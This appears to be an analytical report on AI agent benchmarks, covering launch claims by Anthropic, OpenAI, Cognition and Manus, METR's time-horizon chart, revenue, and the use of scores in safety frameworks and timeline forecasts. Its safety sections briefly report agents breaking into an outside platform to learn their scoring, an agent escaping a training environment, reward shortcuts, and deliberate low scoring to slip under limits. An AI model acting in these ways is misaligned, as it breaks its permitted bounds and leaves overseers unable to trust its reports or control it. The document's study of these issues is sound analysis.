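Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences", but the table has no finance benchmark. Anthropic also recommends Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token, for most everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects little difference between the two except on long, complex or difficult tasks. So even if nearly every score in the table is accurate, a customer with routine work may have little reason to buy Fable 5.2.

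### How OpenAI presented its rival models

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later and led with a different benchmark. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said the model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost. It noted that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

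Those nine tasks can't account for the whole lead. OpenAI's figures imply scores of about 64.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 59.0% for Fable. If the test has about 150 tasks, Fable would score between 55.5% (failing all nine) and 61.5% (passing all nine), so it would still trail by 3 to 9 points. However, a 5.5-point lead on 150 tasks could easily be chance, and the twentyfold difference in cost matters more to a buyer.

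A company can report a different score for a rival's model than the rival does. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, but Anthropic's table gives it 68.1%, perhaps because of a different harness or setting. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Adding nine points to OpenAI's figure puts the new model just below Fable 5.2, but adding them to Anthropic's figure puts it above. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 on this benchmark but second to it on the company's overall index (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)).

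When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it called it "the best model for software engineering to date", a stronger claim than its own coding table supports. Astra is first on only three of the table's six lines, and Claude models are narrowly ahead on the other three. The table has no score for Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, put Fable 5.1 first on that index with 70 points, against 67 for Astra, though OpenAI may not have had the figure in time.

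The harness made an even bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents learn unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI advertised 99.9%, up from 7.8% for its previous model. EconoTimes reports that the foundation behind the test also recorded 62.7% with its standard harness. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to better match real use, and it mentions the change only for Astra. If the previous model ran in the standard harness, the improvement with the same harness was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

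Scores also depend on how many attempts are allowed. On a test of analysing compiled software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI reported both figures, so a buyer who can't check four answers can use the lower one.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It had built the GDPval benchmark to test such work but gave no GDPval score for Astra.

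### Devin

Cognition launched Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Its main evidence was that Devin had solved 79 of 570 issues (13.86%) in a random quarter of the SWE-bench benchmark. In the launch post, Cognition compared this with 1.96% for the best earlier result without help, and 4.80% for models told which files to edit.

With 570 issues, the margin of error was about 3 points, so the improvement was real. But the earlier systems mostly wrote a change in one go, whereas Devin could run code and try again. Weeks later, Princeton researchers released SWE-agent, an open-source harness that scored about 12% with GPT-4, so much of Devin's advantage evidently came from working as an agent.

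In January 2025, Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI reported in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* that Devin failed 14 of the 20 tasks they tried and succeeded on three, with three inconclusive. They couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. In one case, Devin spent more than a day trying to do something that the hosting service didn't support.

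Three successes in 20 tasks is 15%, almost the same as Devin's launch score of 13.86%. The match may be a coincidence, because Devin had changed since its launch and, with so few tasks, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Still, the benchmark score, which implied that Devin would fail most tasks, was a better guide to these results than the phrase "AI software engineer".

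Investors valued Cognition at a reported $2 billion within weeks of Devin's launch, and at $10.2 billion in September 2025. By then they could also judge the company by its sales, and it had bought the coding-tool company Windsurf. As of late 2026, Cognition still sells Devin and also trains its own models.

### Manus

The Chinese start-up behind Manus published results on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for general assistants, when it launched the general-purpose agent in March 2025. It compared them with the single-attempt scores of OpenAI's deep research agent. OpenAI had also published higher scores that combined the answers from 64 attempts.

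| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI, one attempt | OpenAI, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 86.5% | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| 3 (hardest) | 57.7% | 47.6% | 58.0% |

Comparing Manus with a rival's single-attempt score was fair if Manus also had only one attempt. But its ten-point lead at GAIA's hardest level probably came from only two or three questions, since the public set has 26 questions at that level and Manus's score of 57.7% corresponds to 15 correct answers. Manus was also largely a harness around other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

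Early users had mixed results. Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch asked Manus to order a chicken sandwich and book a flight, and Manus did neither. Even so, Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the venture capital firm Benchmark had led a $75 million investment in Manus that valued the company at about $500 million. In December 2025, Manus announced annualised revenue of more than $100 million, and Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the takeover in April 2026.

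Two months before Meta's offer, Manus had the best result on the Remote Labor Index, completing 2.5% of projects, so Meta was evidently not paying for an agent that could replace freelancers. Manus's customers were paying for something that neither GAIA nor the Remote Labor Index measured well, perhaps because they chose smaller tasks or were happy to finish the work themselves.

### The time-horizon chart as an argument for investment

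METR's time-horizon chart appeals to investors because it seems to give a date for future products. In *2026: This is AGI*, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia extrapolate its seven-month doubling time and expect that by 2028 agents will reliably complete work that takes an expert a day, by 2034 a year, and by 2037 a century. Sequoia has invested in OpenAI, so it gains if others share this view. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers by foxphilip, says that a sizable fraction of global capital is being bet on automated coding, but gives no figure.

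These forecasts go far beyond the data. When Grady and Huang wrote, METR's longest task took a person about 30 hours. The word "reliably" can also mislead, because METR's main chart shows the length of tasks on which agents succeed half the time. A single task can also change a leading model's result. Joel Becker of METR says in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing one task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14 hours to eight or 20.

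In "Against the METR graph", published by Transformer, Witkin argues that the chart can't support conclusions of this kind. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, and timed about three successful attempts per task. It paid people by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most could earn more by working slowly.

Such errors would leave the growth rate unchanged if they affected every task by the same proportion, but Witkin argues that specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose the chart shows horizons rising from 15 minutes to 4 hours in 28 months, which means they doubled four times, or once every seven months. If specialists needed only one hour for the 4-hour tasks but still 15 minutes for the short ones, horizons would have doubled only twice, or once every 14 months.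 Going from day-long to year-long tasks takes about 8.5 doublings, so at that rate it would take ten years instead of five.

Nobody has shown that the distortion is this large, and Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart is almost uninformative. In April 2026, Lee calculated that if the trend continued, models would be able to complete week-long tasks in 2027. On METR's new set of tasks, the leading models performed at about that level in November 2026. The chart has therefore been a good guide to progress on the kind of task METR uses, and if anything too cautious. But it doesn't measure how much customers will pay for that progress, which investors need to know.

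### Whether scores attract capital

No published study appears to isolate the effect of benchmark scores on funding or share prices. Investment followed high scores for Devin and Manus, but their launches also included demonstrations, publicity and new products, and investors may have seen private sales figures. Looking only at funded companies also leaves out those that scored well but raised nothing.

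Economists usually measure how news affects a share price with an event study:

$$\text{abnormal return} = \text{actual return} - (a + b \times \text{market return})$$

Here a and b describe how the share normally moves with the market. If a share that usually follows the market exactly (a = 0, b = 1) rises 5% on a day when the market rises 2%, its abnormal return is 3%. But a company announces scores, prices and features together when it launches a model, so the 3% can't be attributed to the scores. A better test would use days when an independent evaluator published a surprising score well after the launch. Even this test would be difficult for companies whose shares didn't trade publicly at the time.

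Known market reactions to AI releases can't be clearly attributed to benchmark scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model and benchmark results on January 20, 2025, but Nvidia's shares fell 17% a week later, when attention had turned to how cheaply DeepSeek trained its models. In February 2026, shares in legal-information companies such as Thomson Reuters fell sharply after Anthropic released a plug-in for legal work without a headline benchmark score. In both cases, investors seem to have reacted to how the product might affect other companies' profits.

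### Revenue and productivity as tests of value

Revenue is a useful check because customers can stop paying for an agent that doesn't help them. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. These rates imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so the dollar increase also shrank.

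Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year when the best time horizon grew roughly 11 to 18 times, from GPT-5 to the leading models of November. This is weak evidence that the two are connected, because any two fast-growing quantities will appear related. Anthropic also added computing capacity, products and sales staff, which could also have raised revenue.

Sales can overstate an agent's value to users, because customers also pay for failed attempts and an employer may buy agents that its staff barely use. Sales can also fall when an agent becomes more useful. At $3 per attempt, an agent brings in $6 per finished task if it succeeds half the time, but only $4 if it succeeds three quarters of the time. Revenue also excludes whatever a customer gains beyond the price, such as when a $10 run saves $100 of work.

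A company can also sell a lot and still lose money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, more than 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so its investors are relying on far higher sales.

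The use of AI shows little effect on the wider economy so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI rather than from its usefulness, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

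Agents could be valuable to the people who buy them even if Furman's estimate is right. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, about 0.2% of a US economy of roughly $32 trillion, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. Even if customers gained three times what they paid, their total gain would be hard to see in national statistics. Companies also build data centres for demand they expect in later years, and their customers need time to reorganise work around agents.

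Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest in *We tried to automate Epoch* that economic effects also lag behind benchmark scores because benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people. When the researchers judged models' work on their office's regular tasks by the office's own standards, the best models scored 65% on average.

### What benchmark makers sell

Several organisations that publish benchmarks also do business with the companies they rank. Surge AI sells training data, and in October 2026 it released a benchmark of 50 tax assignments. In one, a client who had moved out of a flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly found that either date would qualify for a tax break, but didn't warn that the client would lose the break if the sale fell through and the flat was sold after August 2027 (Surge AI, *DAYJOB*,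 2026). A good adviser would give this warning, but a company that sells training data also gains when a test reveals a weakness that more data could fix.

Scale AI, which helped build the Remote Labor Index, also sells training data. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. The research company SemiAnalysis worked with 14 data suppliers on the 206 tasks in its GDPx benchmark (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

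These interests don't all favor high scores. A data supplier benefits from showing that agents fail, while a company that sells an agent wants its product to do well. Cognition has several interests. Its FrontierCode is listed first in Anthropic's table, it trains models that compete with Anthropic's, and one of its executives praises GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's announcement. Harvey, which sells legal software, is in a similar position. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Harvey's legal benchmark alongside praise from Harvey's head of applied research, and OpenAI's start-up fund was an early investor in Harvey.

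## How benchmark results direct attention to safety

The scores that help companies sell agents also help people judge how dangerous those agents could be. An agent that can finish a week-long software project could help someone attack a hospital's computers, or speed up AI research faster than people can supervise it. Researchers use long-horizon scores to help identify models that may need stronger safeguards and to help forecast when AI will reach dangerous levels of ability.

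### Scores as warning signs

A company's safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. The thresholds for AI research describe effects in the world rather than benchmark scores. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one sign of the most serious level of AI self-improvement is that developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold of two years' progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

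Such effects are visible only once they are happening, so companies look for earlier signs in test results. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says first appeared in Anthropic's safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fits a line to its best models' scores over time and checks whether a new model is well above it. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The later but less capable Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above it, within the margin of error.

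METR used the same index in its independent assessment of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that acceleration, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method. A 1.9-fold acceleration means that one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. Anthropic's 2025 threshold sounds similar, but it used a different starting period and was based on growth in effective training compute rather than benchmark points.

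METR warned that the figure could be too high because of overfitting to benchmarks, or because Anthropic's earlier growth had been comparatively slow. Besides the scores, it considered internal data and interviews with staff. In informal polls, some staff guessed that AI had sped up progress as much as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight. It found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training work on their own. This finding is better evidence about the threshold than a few more points on the index would be.

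### Scores as inputs to forecasts

In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than its earlier models had.

The new model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version relied on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead changed two of the model's inputs in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

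| Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for horizons to double | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs | 3 years | 1 year |
| Median date for an Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |

A simplified calculation shows how much these inputs matter. If T is the horizon needed, h the current horizon and D the doubling time:

$$\text{waiting time} = D \times \log_2\frac{T}{h}$$

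Suppose the 80% horizon was one hour in February 2026 and a work year is 2,000 hours. The horizon would take 69 months to reach a work year under the old inputs and 44 months under the new ones, so two changes of judgment bring the date forward by about two years. Naam argues that benchmark-based 80% horizons are 33 times too long for real research. If so, correcting them would add five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace.

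The full model gives earlier dates than this calculation, partly because it allows each doubling to come sooner than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the parameter that controls this effect could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note proposes a model with eight parameters instead of 33.

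In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They prefer the uplift method, which extrapolates how fast uplift minus one doubles. For example, if engineers are 1.5 times as fast, uplift minus one is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, engineers will be twice as fast after six months, three times after a year and five times after 18 months.

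The forecasters therefore now prefer to base their predictions on a measure of usefulness. Usefulness is closer to what they want to predict than a benchmark score is, but it is much harder to measure.

The November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied heavily on METR's work at Anthropic. METR had estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8). They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

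The same calculation with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times gives a result between 1.2 and 2.4. The 80% is also uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind each number, so outsiders can't examine it.

So far, measured progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated it at about 65% of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in.

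### When one success is enough

An agent that is too unreliable to prepare tax returns, which need to be right nearly every time, could still be dangerous. An attacker using it to break into a company can try repeatedly and may need it to work only once. If each of 50 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The attempts may not be independent, though, because an agent often gets the same result each time it tries a task, and defenders may respond to a failed attack. In each of these invented cases, the average success rate on a first attempt is 5%.

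| Situation | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 5% chance | 92% |
| One target in 20 always falls and the rest never do; all attempts at one target | 5% |
| The same, but each attempt at a different random target | 92% |
| Each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack | 34% |

An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can get around the second case by changing targets. They may also be able to vary their attempts at one target by changing the model or the instructions. Other harmful plans need reliability as much as ordinary work does. An agent that has to stay hidden on a network for 100 days, with a 1% chance of discovery each day, will succeed only 37% of the time.

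The same agent can have very different horizons at different success rates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. The 90% horizon matters more for unattended work. Someone searching for a security flaw can try repeatedly, so the 50% horizon matters more to them, and even that may underestimate what they can achieve.

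The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that any success rate above zero would be transformative for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs. On this view, a rise from 0% to 2% on a dangerous task could matter more than a rise from 50% to 80%, although the second looks much larger on a chart.

Agents' failures in everyday use are therefore weak evidence that they are safe, but a high benchmark score isn't enough to show that they are dangerous. The agent may have used shortcuts to earn part of its score, the model may refuse harmful requests, and a real target may have defenders that the benchmark lacks. An agent's performance and safety can also vary independently, as they did in ShellBench's safety checks.

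METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into an outside platform, largely to learn how the evaluation scored them. Any score they earned would have measured their skill at the assigned tasks, but not their willingness to break into the platform.

### What developers publish

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which researchers from Cambridge, MIT and other universities published in February 2026, records what developers disclose about 30 agents. For 25 of them, developers published no internal safety test results, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had public safety evaluations of the agent itself. By comparison, companies put benchmark scores at the top of their launch announcements, as Anthropic did with the 15 lines of results for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

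The index counts only public documents, so some of the 25 developers may have run tests and kept the results private. Many of the agents also run on other companies' models, and those companies may have published their own tests of the models. Such tests don't fully substitute for testing the model and harness together.

The largest AI companies publish much more, in documents usually called system cards. Some of the results in these cards concern both capability and safety. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.7 with the AECI trend is a capability result that the company reports as safety evidence, and Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon covers how far the model can automate AI research. Readers who count the pages or tests in each category could therefore easily misjudge the balance. More importantly, outsiders can rerun many capability benchmarks but often have to trust a company's own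 account of its safety results.

This evidence shows that developers report benchmark scores and safety work unequally, but not that chasing scores takes staff or computing power away from safety work. The unequal reporting could have other causes. Benchmark scores are cheap to produce, easy to compare and good advertising, while a detailed safety test may embarrass the company or show attackers what works. To find out whether benchmark work displaces safety work, researchers would need companies' records of how they divided staff and computing power before and after a benchmark became important to them.

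There is somewhat better evidence that work on automatically graded tasks can create safety problems directly. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a training task rewards a shortcut, the model learns to take shortcuts and may do so elsewhere. But this is a fault in how companies train models, and it could occur even if nobody published benchmark scores.

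### A limit based on perplexity

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. In November, OpenAI proposed that companies limit AI development using perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmark tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests using it to compare developers and set shared safety standards.

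Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the N words (strictly, tokens) that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_N}{N} \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

If a model gave two correct words probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning and after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

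OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

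OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then proposed shared limits that companies could pass only after showing they had adequate safeguards. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

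Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

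| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Perplexity would also have failed to reflect much of what users gained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over roughly that period, the time horizons of the best models grew from minutes to hours.

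Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions.

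Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Across 19 open-weight models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore about 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might well be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more money and effort into the methods it doesn't restrict.

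Besides loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a fully trained model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results. These measures cover more of what makes a model dangerous than loss alone, but the capability measure would be an index like AECI, which has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it is built from. A limit on that index would also give companies, which normally want high scores, a reason to seek low ones, and they could easily make an agent do badly by giving it a poor harness or too little time.

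### False alarms and complacency

If people overreact to an inflated score, they may delay useful work and be slower to believe the next warning. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", although it paused after an agent escaped from a training environment, not because of a score.

METR's estimate for Anthropic could be partly a false alarm. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores also started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same training method arriving later rather than from agents helping to build their successors. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the gains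 in late 2025.

Reinforcement learning can't explain OpenAI's faster fall in pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss before the reinforcement learning stage. The faster fall is some evidence that progress really has sped up, but it comes from a different company and a small set of test data. The Epoch index and METR's own capability index don't show the same break in OpenAI's trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

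Agents that are harmless today because they are unreliable may not stay harmless. Even people who follow the measurements closely have underestimated how fast agents improve. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. Within two months, METR's estimate had risen from about five hours to 12, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. By November, the leading models had reached a time horizon of about a work week, though on a new set of tasks.

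Usefulness can change just as quickly. AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's first trial, in early 2025, yet within a year METR was struggling to find developers willing to work without it.
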